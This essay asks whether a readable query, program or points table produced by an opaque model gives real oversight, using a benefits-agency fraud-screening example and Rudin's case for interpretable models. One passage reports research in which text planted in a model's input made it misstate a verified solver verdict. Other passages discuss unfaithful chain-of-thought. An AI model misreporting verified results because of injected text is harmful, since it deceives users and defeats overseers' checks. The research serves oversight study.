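# Does a readable step after an opaque model provide real oversight?

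## The arrangement, and what counts as oversight

Many AI systems reach a decision in two stages. A model first produces something a person can read, such as a database query, a short program, a list of named features or a plan. A simple mechanism with known rules then turns that item into an outcome. Nobody can follow how the model arrived at the item, but a person with modest training can read it and check what the mechanism did with it.

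A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the process is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. People disagree about how far a readable second stage makes up for an opaque first one. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI models pass plain-text files from one stage to the next, and calls it a "glass-box AI workflow" because a person can open and read every file. It cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who prefers models that people can follow to after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a framework for judging work that people produce with AI's help, is more cautious. It asks for supporting evidence alongside the readable product, because code can run and still be too hard for an auditor to follow.

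### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation piece by piece. Developers adjust billions of numerical settings, rather than writing rules by hand, until the program predicts its training text well. They then train it further to follow instructions. An engineer with access to the settings could in principle trace the arithmetic behind any answer, but the numbers have no labels showing what they represent, so the arithmetic alone would not give the reasons for the answer.

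On its own, a language model only outputs text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names an operation and its details ("run this query", "open this page"). The surrounding software recognises the call, carries it out and returns the result as more text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model that works through a task by repeating this cycle. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists what one might want to make visible in an agent: its goals, beliefs, plans, memory and policies, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and the outcomes. Some of these are much easier to observe than others. Tool inputs and outputs pass through ordinary software, which can easily log them. Goals and beliefs are not stored in any file, so an observer has to infer them.

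A little notation keeps the parts distinct. Write *g* for the opaque model, *X* for everything it receives (the instruction, a description of the database, any documents) and *A* for the readable item, the artifact. Write *T* for the executor, the transparent component that turns the artifact into an outcome by known rules, *D* for the data it works on and *Y* for the outcome. Then

*A* = *g*(*X*), and *Y* = *T*(*A*, *D*).

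Someone who holds *A* and *D* and knows *T* can recompute *Y* while knowing nothing about *g*. That is the attraction of the arrangement. The limitation is that many different inputs, and many different models, could have produced the same *A*, so nobody can work backwards from *A* alone to the process behind it. (Language models usually involve some random choice as well. The same *X* may yield one query today and a different one tomorrow, and *g*(*X*) stands for whichever came out.)

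For an agent, the pair of equations repeats at each step. At step *t* the model produces *A*ₜ = *g*(*X*ₜ), the tool returns *Y*ₜ = *T*(*A*ₜ, *D*ₜ), and the next input *X*ₜ₊₁ contains *X*ₜ, *A*ₜ and *Y*ₜ. Each call is as readable as a single query, but it may depend on everything before it, and a long task can involve hundreds of calls.

### Three families of artifact

Queries, programs and tool calls are executed artifacts. The executor runs them, so they help produce the outcome. If the query had contained a different number, the database would have returned a different list.

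A second family consists of named concepts or scores that feed a simple predictor. An opaque model reads a claimant's file and outputs, say, "unstable housing: 0.8", and a points table or weighted sum turns such values into a result. Public agencies already use predictors of this simple kind without an opaque model in front. Cnaf, France's national family-benefits agency, scores households for the risk of an overpayment above €600 over six months, and in January 2026 it put the variables, weights and code online. The method is logistic regression, which gives a probability

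*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ)).

Each *x* is a fact about the household and each *b* is its weight. Raising *x*ᵢ by one unit multiplies the odds by e^*b*ᵢ, the odds ratio. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, and a negative weight lowers them. In Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the agency's director of statistics says it kept this method because people can read and explain it. The French *x*'s are facts from administrative records, such as income level or the number of times a household has moved on and off minimum-income support. When an opaque model supplies the *x*'s, the weights are just as visible, but nobody can trace the origin of the numbers they multiply.

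The remaining family is narrated artifacts, such as plans, written reasoning and closing summaries. In these the model describes what it will do, is doing or has done, and nothing executes the text. We can picture the model as producing a pair (*A*, *N*), of which only *A* goes into *T*, so deleting the narration *N* afterward would not change *Y*. Written reasoning fits this picture slightly less well, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues, and *N* may therefore influence the *A* that follows. How much it does is an empirical question, which fluent prose does not settle. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats checking that such text looks coherent and covers the expected reasoning as only a sanity check. It bases stronger evidence on whether the text lets people answer questions about the whole computation, and on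 how much of the information in the text people can understand.

The same text can belong to different families depending on how it is used. For example, a plan is narration if a user reads and forgets it, but it becomes an executed artifact if software carries out its steps one by one.

### A benefits agency

An invented example will make this concrete. A benefits agency has 10,000 current claims and too few staff to review them all. It gives a language model an instruction (find claims that merit a fraud review) and a description of its database. The model writes a query:

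```
SELECT claim_id FROM claims
WHERE address_changes >= 3
AND months_on_benefit > 12;
```

The query selects every claim with three or more address changes and over twelve months on benefit. The database engine runs it and returns 400 claims, 4% of the total, which go to staff for review. The query is *A*, the engine is *T*, the table of claims is *D*, and the list of 400 is *Y*. *Y* is a selection, not a finding of fraud.

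The example is fictional, but agencies do select claims by computer, and some have used address history. From 2017 Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to flag suspected fraud among the city's 30,000 welfare recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom that analyzed the model. The model passed 315 inputs through 500 decision trees. *rotterdam risk scores* shows one tree in which a branch depends on whether the person has lived at their address for less than 4,550 days, about twelve and a half years. Cnaf, by contrast, left address and place of residence out of its score, along with nationality and gender, to limit discrimination. Where someone lives is different from how often they move, but an agency that worried about one would have reason to think about the other.

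Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags potential problems in food-assistance cases. It adds that payment errors in that programme include underpayments and are largely unintentional. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks claims to its main working-age benefit for review, with staff making all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department stated in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The invented agency therefore goes further than the British department says it does.

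In France, selection seems to matter even when a person still decides what to do about each claim. Cnaf stresses that a human inspector decides on every check and may weigh other information. But the inspectors' software sorts files by score, and inspectors check the top 1% almost exhaustively, according to minutes of the agency's own ethics committee quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026).

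Suppose that one of the 400 claimants has four address changes on file and 26 months on benefit, and that the agency gives the claimant the query and their record. The claimant can verify that the query selects their claim, since it requires at least three address changes and more than twelve months on benefit. If one of the recorded changes was only a clerk correcting a flat number, the true count is three and the claim still qualifies. If two were corrections, the claim doesn't qualify, and the claimant has found an error worth reporting. The claimant can also see that the query has no condition on nationality, age or number of children.

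The claimant cannot learn from the query why it uses address changes, or why the threshold is three rather than two or five. The model may have picked up an association between moving and fraud from its training text. Someone at the agency may have mentioned addresses in the instruction, or the column may have come early in the description of the database. Any of these could have led to the same three lines of code.

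### Three questions about one query

Someone who oversees the agency might ask what was done, whether it was right, or why the model chose it. People often call answering any of these "explaining the decision", but each question requires different evidence.

An auditor can establish what was done from the query and the data, by running the query again on the same table and comparing the lists. Whether it was right depends on facts and standards outside the query: what the law permits, and whether frequent movers have more wrongful claims. If staff find fraud in 12 of the 400, and in 3 of every 100 claims that they pick at random, both rates are 3% and the criterion has done no better than random selection. The auditor can say so without knowing how the model came up with the criterion. Why the model chose address changes is a question about *g*. An answer might help an auditor guess where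 else the model will go wrong, but it would not by itself show whether the criterion was good, because a model can arrive at a sound criterion for a bad reason.

### Open in one respect, closed in another

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, though words like "transparent" and "glass box" suggest a single quantity. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel's main claim is that each can occur without the others.

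Cosmologists ran the same mathematical model on two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about, although everyone understood the algorithm. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and reading the code would not reveal this. Creel's example closest to the benefits agency concerns scores that courts use to predict reoffending. Where police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct, a score that relies on prior arrests is skewed against those groups. The algorithm and the code may both appear sound, so one has to know how people collected the data to see the problem.

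The agency's query is functionally transparent to anyone who can read it. Its structure is harder to understand. In the standard database language, a comparison with a missing value does not count as true, so the query leaves out any claim with no recorded start date without warning, and a reader who does not know this convention will misjudge who was eligible for the list. Understanding a particular run also requires knowing which night's copy of the table the engine used, and whether "address_changes" counted moves or just edits to the address field. The language model is functionally opaque even to an engineer who has all its settings. As Creel points out about neural networks generally, we may know how a network learned, and be able to trace its units one by one, without knowing what procedure it has learned.

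La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, and fourteen other organisations are challenging the French score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Because the weights are published, they can argue about the rule itself, in which any legally protected characteristic with an odds ratio above 1 raises people's scores. To argue about the rule's effects, they needed an internal agency study that compared the top 5% of scores with all recipients. They read it as showing that people on minimum-income support and families receiving the disabled-child allowance, among others, are over-represented at the top. The agency disputes the study's reliability. The published code covers only the version in use since January 2026, and when La Quadrature du Net filed in February, the agency had not yet answered its request for the previous one. *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation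 de la CNAF* (2026), by the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union in the coalition, welcomes the publication but says that transparency alone is not enough.

### What oversight has to enable

Creel sets aside secrecy and information that its recipients cannot understand, to concentrate on obstacles that even skilled builders and users cannot overcome. An assessment of oversight has to include both, because most claimants are not database engineers and most agencies do not volunteer their queries. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "transparency" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for what the people who deal with it know or understand. A query can be transparent in the first sense even if the claimant it selects does not know why they were selected. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, similarly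 object that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

It is safer to define oversight as the ability of someone other than the system to understand a decision, find its faults and get it corrected. This ability comes in degrees and varies from person to person, so the agency's auditor may have a lot of it while the claimant has almost none.

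This definition is close to the one in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), but covers more people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and measures its effectiveness by the harm it prevents. It holds that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. Its definition is meant for overseers who are trained and explicitly assigned to the role. The definition used here also includes the person affected by the decision, who has no such assignment but often knows best whether the record is wrong. That person's power to challenge the decision is called contestability.

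Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer must meet: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access to the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. A readable artifact bears mainly on epistemic access. It does not help an overseer who is too bored to pay attention or would rather not find a problem, and it does not confer causal power. Sterz and colleagues exclude mere observers and people with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an office that ignores objections by default. A claimant who receives a copy of the query but has nobody to send a correction to is an observer in this sense. A clerk who may cancel any review but sees only a list of 400 claim numbers has causal power but cannot tell when to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed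 oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

How much of the system a person can see at once also matters. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together and redesign the system if need be. The claimant with four genuine moves will find no fault in the query, the record or the engine's work, because there is none on that one claim. But suppose most of the 400 are families whom the city itself has repeatedly moved between temporary flats. To discover that, someone needs the whole list and the housing records, and to fix it they need the authority to change the query.

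## The case for interpretable models, and whether it carries over

An agency that finds an opaque model hard to oversee could instead use an inherently interpretable one, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. Examples include short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees and points tables. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached.

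Rudin argues that after-the-fact explanations of an opaque model cannot be fully faithful to it, and that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones on structured data (columns with a clear meaning, such as age or number of missed payments). Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models unless someone shows that none is good enough. Rudin had in mind models that predict something about a person, such as whether the police will arrest them again. A language model that writes a query does a different job, so it isn't obvious which parts of the argument still apply.

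### Why explanations made afterwards fall short

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output made separately from the computation that produced it. Usually it is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, use short programs for this. To explain one prediction, their method makes many random variations of the person's record, feeds them to the opaque model and notes the answers. It then searches for a program *p* that minimises

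*L*(*f*, *p*, *Z*, Π) + Ω(*p*).

Here *f* is the opaque model and *Z* is the set of variations. *L* measures how often *p* and *f* disagree on those variations, and Π gives more weight to the ones close to the original record. Ω penalises long programs. The prototype allowed only programs with fewer than eight elements. Singh and colleagues also tried the prototype on decision trees, where they could compare the explanation with the real rule. One program, for a patient in a hospital readmission dataset, was almost correct, except that it assumed the patient was alive.

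Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". An explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace the model. One that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it does not know whether their own case is among them.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still have little faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced those outputs. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The newsroom ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that never sees it.

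This seems right, but it does not show that an imperfect explanation is useless. An explanation can leave things out and still be true of the part it covers. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly replies to Rudin that explanations of single decisions can complement a broader understanding of the model, and that researchers should refine and validate them rather than give them up. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a middle position on their use in science, arguing that they can support a hypothesis that outside evidence corroborates but cannot show by themselves how the phenomenon works.

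Researchers can also measure how much an explanation misses. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from the explanations alone and compares its accuracy with the opaque model's. On the datasets it covers, the gap is small. This is evidence that the two agree on outputs, but the two models in the COMPAS dispute also agreed on outputs and may have used different inputs. Rudin had warned that anyone who adds an explanation to an opaque model has two models to troubleshoot, and the same work provides a small example. An explanation tool's output had several entries, and during development, reading the one that seemed the obvious choice reversed every explanation, so that factors that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. The developers caught the mistake and wrote a test for it.

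### How much accuracy a simple model gives up

Rudin's best-known evidence on accuracy is a rule list that fits in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of true and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Having more entries on a form also makes an error more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

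The rules look like something a probation officer might have made up, but an algorithm called CORELS found them. It searches for the rule list that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

With *λ* = 0.01, an additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute and could prove that no list scored better.

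A 2018 credit-scoring contest provides similar evidence. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, in which each variable has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of the curves. It performed as well as the opaque entries and won a prize. Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York suggests that readability can also improve accuracy. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but the team found faults in the data because they could read the models, and correcting those faults helped more than any change of algorithm.

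Rudin explains the success of simple models through the Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. Suppose that for every complex model there is a simple one that behaves almost identically, say within a distance *δ*. Then any ball of radius *δ* that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple and accurate model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that if several such balls fit without overlapping, there are at least that many simple, accurate models.

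Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. In a noisy problem, such as predicting loan default or benefit fraud, two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models generalise poorly, so analysts choose from simpler ones, many of which turn out about equally good. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not noisy, because the correct label for a given picture doesn't vary. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate problems of this kind, but writes that they "haven't made a dent" in noisy ones.

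That last claim looks too strong as of late 2026. The newest opaque competitors are tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables and then apply to a new table without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter. The foundation model TabPFN-3 came first with 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. In a further test on six of the datasets, with the default rate set at 15%, TabPFN-3 reached 0.783 and logistic regression 0.716.

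Rudin could fairly reply that Baesens and colleagues tested neither additive models nor carefully optimised trees. She counts both as simple, along with any other model that would fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. She regards plain logistic regression as too simple for most problems, because it forces risk to rise or fall steadily with a variable such as age, even when the real relation bends. Logistic regression also beat its rivals on average predicted default rate, which was off by only 0.08 percentage points across the datasets, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14, by 1.42 points on average.

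*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, includes an additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine. It scored 1292 on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to rate players from their wins and losses, and the best opaque model scored 1569. That gap means the opaque model should win about 83% of comparisons between the two. In November 2026 the benchmark covered 51 datasets and 99 methods, and a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular won 95% of its comparisons, according to *TabAbax* (2026).

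Elo measures how often a model wins, not the margin, which may be tiny. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one. This means that out of 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the opaque model ranks about 17 more in the right order. Older comparisons are also mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks, where the penalty for using interpretable models was limited. It also describes work on public policy that found no direct trade-off.

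So on noisy tables of data, a readable model often loses little accuracy, but one can't assume it loses none. Rudin's policy proposals hold up reasonably well given this. The stronger would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker would only require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. An agency could then see whether choosing an interpretable model meant giving up 17 pairs in a thousand or 70, and decide whether a rule that claimants can read was worth that loss.

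### Objections from medicine, images and text

Some medical ethicists reject the demand for interpretable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium today without being sure why it steadies mood. Doctors have also acted on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. These ethicists think it is more important to test whether a tool works for the job at hand, and they argue that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to read means accepting missed diagnoses.

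In the usual counterexample, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to pneumonia patients' hospital records and saw that it had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Hospitals had been treating asthmatic patients aggressively, so more of them survived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an opaque model would have applied the same pattern to the next asthmatic patient without anyone noticing. The ethicists answer that the model correctly predicted the risk of death under current care, and that the error would be using it to decide who needs care.

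They are right about that, but the example still counts in favour of reading the model. A test on past patients would not have exposed the danger, since those patients had received the extra treatment too. A hospital would have to run a trial of the decision itself to find the danger by testing. A doctor who could see the curve for asthma only had to notice that it went the wrong way. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) makes the same case for survival predictions, where a reader can compare the factors behind a patient's risk with medical knowledge. Trials are still needed, such as comparing the benefits agency's selected claims with randomly picked ones.

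With images and text, however, there may be no simple model to choose. No short list of rules turns an English instruction into a database query. The Rashomon set argument doesn't help here, because it assumes that a simple model lies close to every complex one. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) likewise holds that the trade-off need not arise for tabular data, but treats images and natural language as a separate case.

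The agency's real task, though, is to pick claims for review, which is a noisy problem on tabular data. If it has kept the results of past reviews, it could fit a points table to them and do without the language model, much as France's family-benefits agency uses logistic regression. The language model is more attractive to an agency that has no such records or whose questions change every week.

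For images, Rudin proposed in 2018 building some readability into the network. A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with parts of stored training pictures, then adds up the similarities using visible weights. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin stresses that the network actually computes its label from these comparisons, rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation. But an opaque network still determines what counts as similar. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) showed in *Birds look like cars* that such a network could classify birds with 85% accuracy while comparing them with pictures of cars.

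### When only the last stage is readable

The bird classifier's last step is a weighted sum that anyone could check with a calculator. Whether that makes the whole system interpretable depends on how much of the result comes from the earlier steps.

Consider a lender that gives each applicant a total, *S* = *M* + 3*R*. *M* is the number of missed payments, with weight 1, and *R* is a risk score from an opaque model, with weight 3. Suppose that the lender has scaled both so that they have the same variance *σ*², and that they are independent. Then

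Var(*S*) = 1²*σ*² + 3²*σ*² = 10*σ*²,

and 9*σ*² of this comes from *R*. So 90% of the variation in the total comes from the part nobody can read. The weights suggest a ratio of three to one, but variance depends on their squares, so the true ratio is nine to one. The correlation between *S* and *R* is √0.9, or about 0.95, which means that the points table ranks applicants in nearly the same order as the opaque score would on its own.

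Real inputs would probably be correlated, since people who miss payments tend to look risky in other ways. If *M* and *R* have correlation *ρ*, the variance becomes (10 + 6*ρ*)*σ*². With *ρ* = 0.5 that is 13*σ*², of which 1*σ*² comes from missed payments, 9*σ*² from the opaque score and 3*σ*² from the two together, with no unique way to divide that last part between them. If the lender swapped the weights and the inputs were independent, the opaque score would account for only 10% of the variance. This kind of readability is therefore a matter of degree, and the published table isn't enough to determine the degree, because it also depends on how much each input varies.

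With an interpretable model, an applicant who finds a wrongly recorded missed payment can have it removed and see the total fall. But if an opaque model produces the risk score and the lender multiplies it by three, the applicant can check only the multiplication, which won't show whether the score is wrong.

In the benefits query, the opaque model wrote the rule and the agency's own records supply the values, whereas in the points table people wrote the rule and the opaque model supplies a value for each applicant. Once the query exists, selecting claims involves no opaque computation. The query has only two conditions and fits easily on an index card, so by Rudin's standards it is an interpretable model. Her objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply to it either, because the query makes the selection and so cannot misdescribe how the selection happened. A program of the kind that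 Singh and colleagues generate, by contrast, imitates a decision that some other model has made, and deleting it would leave that decision unchanged.

The agency gets the readability of an interpretable model without the evidence of accuracy that Rudin's argument relies on. Few judges could follow the search that CORELS used to find its three rules, and Rudin doesn't ask them to. But that search had a stated goal and dataset, so anyone can measure how well the rules perform. The language model had no record of past fraud to work from, so its query may be excellent or no better than choosing claims at random.

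### What a readable last stage would have to provide

The claim that a readable last stage gives oversight needs its own premises. The argument below is a reconstruction, since neither Rudin nor the critics state it in this form.

1. A person can follow the last stage.
2. The artifact determines the outcome, given the data.
3. The artifact's terms mean what they say.
4. The record is complete, so that nothing that mattered happened outside it.
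5. A reader can judge whether the artifact was the right one, either from the reasons for it or from an independent standard.
6. Someone can find faults and get them corrected.

If all six conditions hold, a readable last stage does give oversight, but the argument fails if any one of them does not. The lender's points table satisfies the first two but has trouble with the third, because an applicant cannot tell from the name "risk score" what the number measures. The benefits query might satisfy the first three but fail the fourth, if the language model produced five queries and the agency kept only the last.

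Premise 1 is the easiest to satisfy, although a readable format doesn't guarantee it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow. A person could read any one of the 500 trees in Rotterdam's fraud model and still be unable to work out what all 500 would do together. Rudin cites a finding from psychology that people can handle about five to nine items at once.

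How much length matters also depends on the reader. Suppose the agency's query had a hundred alternative conditions joined by "or". A claimant would only need to see the one that matched their record to understand why they were selected. An auditor who wanted to know what sort of people the query picks out would have to understand all hundred and how they overlap. An agency can avoid most of the problems with length by keeping its artifacts short, but this does much less to secure premises 2 to 6, which the following sections test in turn.

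## Whether the artifact determines the outcome

Premise 2 holds that the artifact determines the outcome, given the data. For the benefits agency, this means that anyone with the query and the table of claims could work out the list of 400, and that learning what instruction the language model received would not change their answer. In the earlier notation, where *A* is the artifact, *D* the data, *X* the model's input and *Y* the outcome, the condition is

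P(*Y* | *A*, *D*, *X*) = P(*Y* | *A*, *D*).

*X* may be very informative to someone who hasn't seen the query. The condition only requires that *X* adds no information once they have seen it. With a database engine as the executor, every probability is 0 or 1, provided that *D* includes everything the engine uses. If a query uses today's date, for instance, *D* must include the date.

The equation alone is too weak, because a description that has no effect on the outcome can satisfy it. Suppose the model writes an accurate English summary of the query's two conditions after the engine has run. Someone with this summary and the table could also reconstruct the list, and *X* would again add nothing. But the engine did not use the summary, so deleting it would not change the list.

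### Editing the artifact

To tell the query from the summary, one has to intervene. An auditor edits the artifact, keeps the data fixed, runs the system again and checks whether the outcome changes as the edit implies. Statisticians write do(*A* = *a*′) for setting *A* to *a*′ by hand, as opposed to observing that it happens to be *a*′. The artifact determines the outcome if, for every edit *a*′ that the executor can run,

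P(*Y* = *T*(*a*′, *D*) | do(*A* = *a*′), *D*, *X*) = 1.

If 150 of the 400 claims have exactly three address changes, raising the query's threshold from three to four should shrink the list to the other 250. The same edit to the summary leaves the list at 400. The outcome must also change in the way the edit implies. If the edited query returned 250 claims that were not on the original list, the outcome would depend on the query but would not follow from it.

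*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) includes a similar criterion in its definition of faithfulness, which is that altering the justification should alter the prediction accordingly. The model it studies has lists of numbers as its intermediate steps, and the paper concedes that nobody can run the test by editing them. Written reasoning is easier to edit. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on what it wrote. Larger, more capable models often relied on their written reasoning less than smaller ones, and models relied on it less for easier addition problems. This makes sense, since a model that can do a sum without writing it out needs the writing less.

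Whether written reasoning determines the outcome depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to test each combination. An executed artifact determines the outcome because of how the surrounding software works, whichever model wrote the artifact. An auditor can confirm this by inspecting the software.

### Letting a program produce the answer

In 2022 researchers began to have language models write programs instead of answers, at first mainly to improve accuracy. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives a model a few sample questions, each with a short Python program. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by their price and subtracts the result from 23. The samples include no final answers. The model then writes a program for a new question, and the Python interpreter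 runs it.

When the model wrote a program and an interpreter ran it, this solved 72.0% of a standard set of school maths problems, compared with 65.6% when the same model reasoned in words. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, the scores were 61.2% and 23.1%, a much larger difference. They examined 25 cases of reasoning in words, and in 16 of them the model wrote nearly the same steps for the large numbers as for the small ones. It had mostly set the problem up properly and then got the arithmetic wrong, a mistake an interpreter doesn't make.

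Some of these programs also contain comments in English. The interpreter skips them, so rewriting every comment would leave the answer unchanged. One file can therefore hold both an executed artifact and a narrated one.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses the same arrangement for interpretability. In one of its examples, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to hospital, Dorothy's son Vincent turns up, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The language model translates the story into two relations, that Vincent is Dorothy's son and that Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. A small program then looks up "son of a daughter" in a table of family rules and returns "grandson". Changing "son" to "daughter" in the first relation should make the program return "granddaughter".

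A model's ordinary written reasoning is not guaranteed to determine its answer. Lyu and colleagues show a maths problem for which a model answered 0, a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning. Their method was more accurate than ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks, with relative gains of 6.3% on maths word problems and 21.4% on questions about family relations.

The paper does not claim that the translation is interpretable, and its main experiments did nothing to make the English parts of the output agree with the code. This matters for readers who can't follow code, because they will rely on the English, which is never executed. If the benefits agency wants to send claimants a plain-language version of its query, it would do better to generate it from the query by fixed rules than to ask the model for it.

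A language model can also be used after the solver has finished. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model translates a logic puzzle into symbols, a solver works out the answer, and a "Result Interpreter" turns the answer back into English. The interpreter may be a set of rules or another language model. *Logic-LM* describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the translation is correct, but this seems to confuse whether the translation is correct with whether the answer follows from it. If the translation is wrong, the solver's answer still follows from it but solves the wrong problem. However, if the interpreter is a language model, the translation may no longer determine the final answer.

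Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, study this last step. Some solvers issue a certificate, a proof that anyone can check, but it covers only the solver's verdict, not the sentence a model then writes for the user. In their experiments, text planted in the model's input could make it report the opposite of a verified verdict. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every such reversal only by comparing the stated conclusion with the verdict. But software that can make this comparison could instead report the verdict by a fixed rule, as they recommend.

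### Workflows with isolated steps

Determination is harder to secure in an agent, where each call may depend on everything before it. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, describe a language for writing AI workflows in which every step receives only the inputs that the plan declares for it. If one step summarises a document and the next receives only the summary, the next step cannot draw on the original. Write *I*ₜ for the declared inputs of step *t*, and *H*ₜ for everything else that happened earlier in the run. Isolation should then ensure that

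P(*Y*ₜ | *I*ₜ, *H*ₜ) = P(*Y*ₜ | *I*ₜ).

This has the same form as the condition on the query, but an auditor can predict less from it. NormCode distinguishes steps that call a language model from steps that only group, select or move data. The data-handling steps follow fixed rules, so an auditor can predict what an edit will do. When a step calls a model, the auditor knows the exact input but has no rule for predicting the output.

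NormCode makes the intervention test practical. A user can pause a run before any step, inspect and change the step's input, and then resume or start a separate branch. If the step calls a model, the user would have to repeat the run several times with and without the edit, because the output can vary by chance. The evidence that this works is thin so far. Guan and colleagues report 100% accuracy on adding numbers in various bases and used the language to run its own compiler, but neither exercise involved an auditor looking for a fault.

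### When the model acts again after the query

Suppose the benefits agency can review only 50 of the 400 claims. It gives the 400 records back to the language model and asks it to put the most suspicious first. Nothing about the query has changed, and the engine still runs it exactly as written. But what matters to a claimant is now whether they are in the top 50. If *L* is the list that the query returns, then

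*L* = *T*(*A*, *D*), and *Y* = *h*(*L*, *D*, *X*),

where *h* is the model's ranking. Premise 2 holds for *L* and fails for *Y*. Two claimants might both have four address changes and 26 months on benefit, and only one of them might face a review. The query cannot account for the difference.

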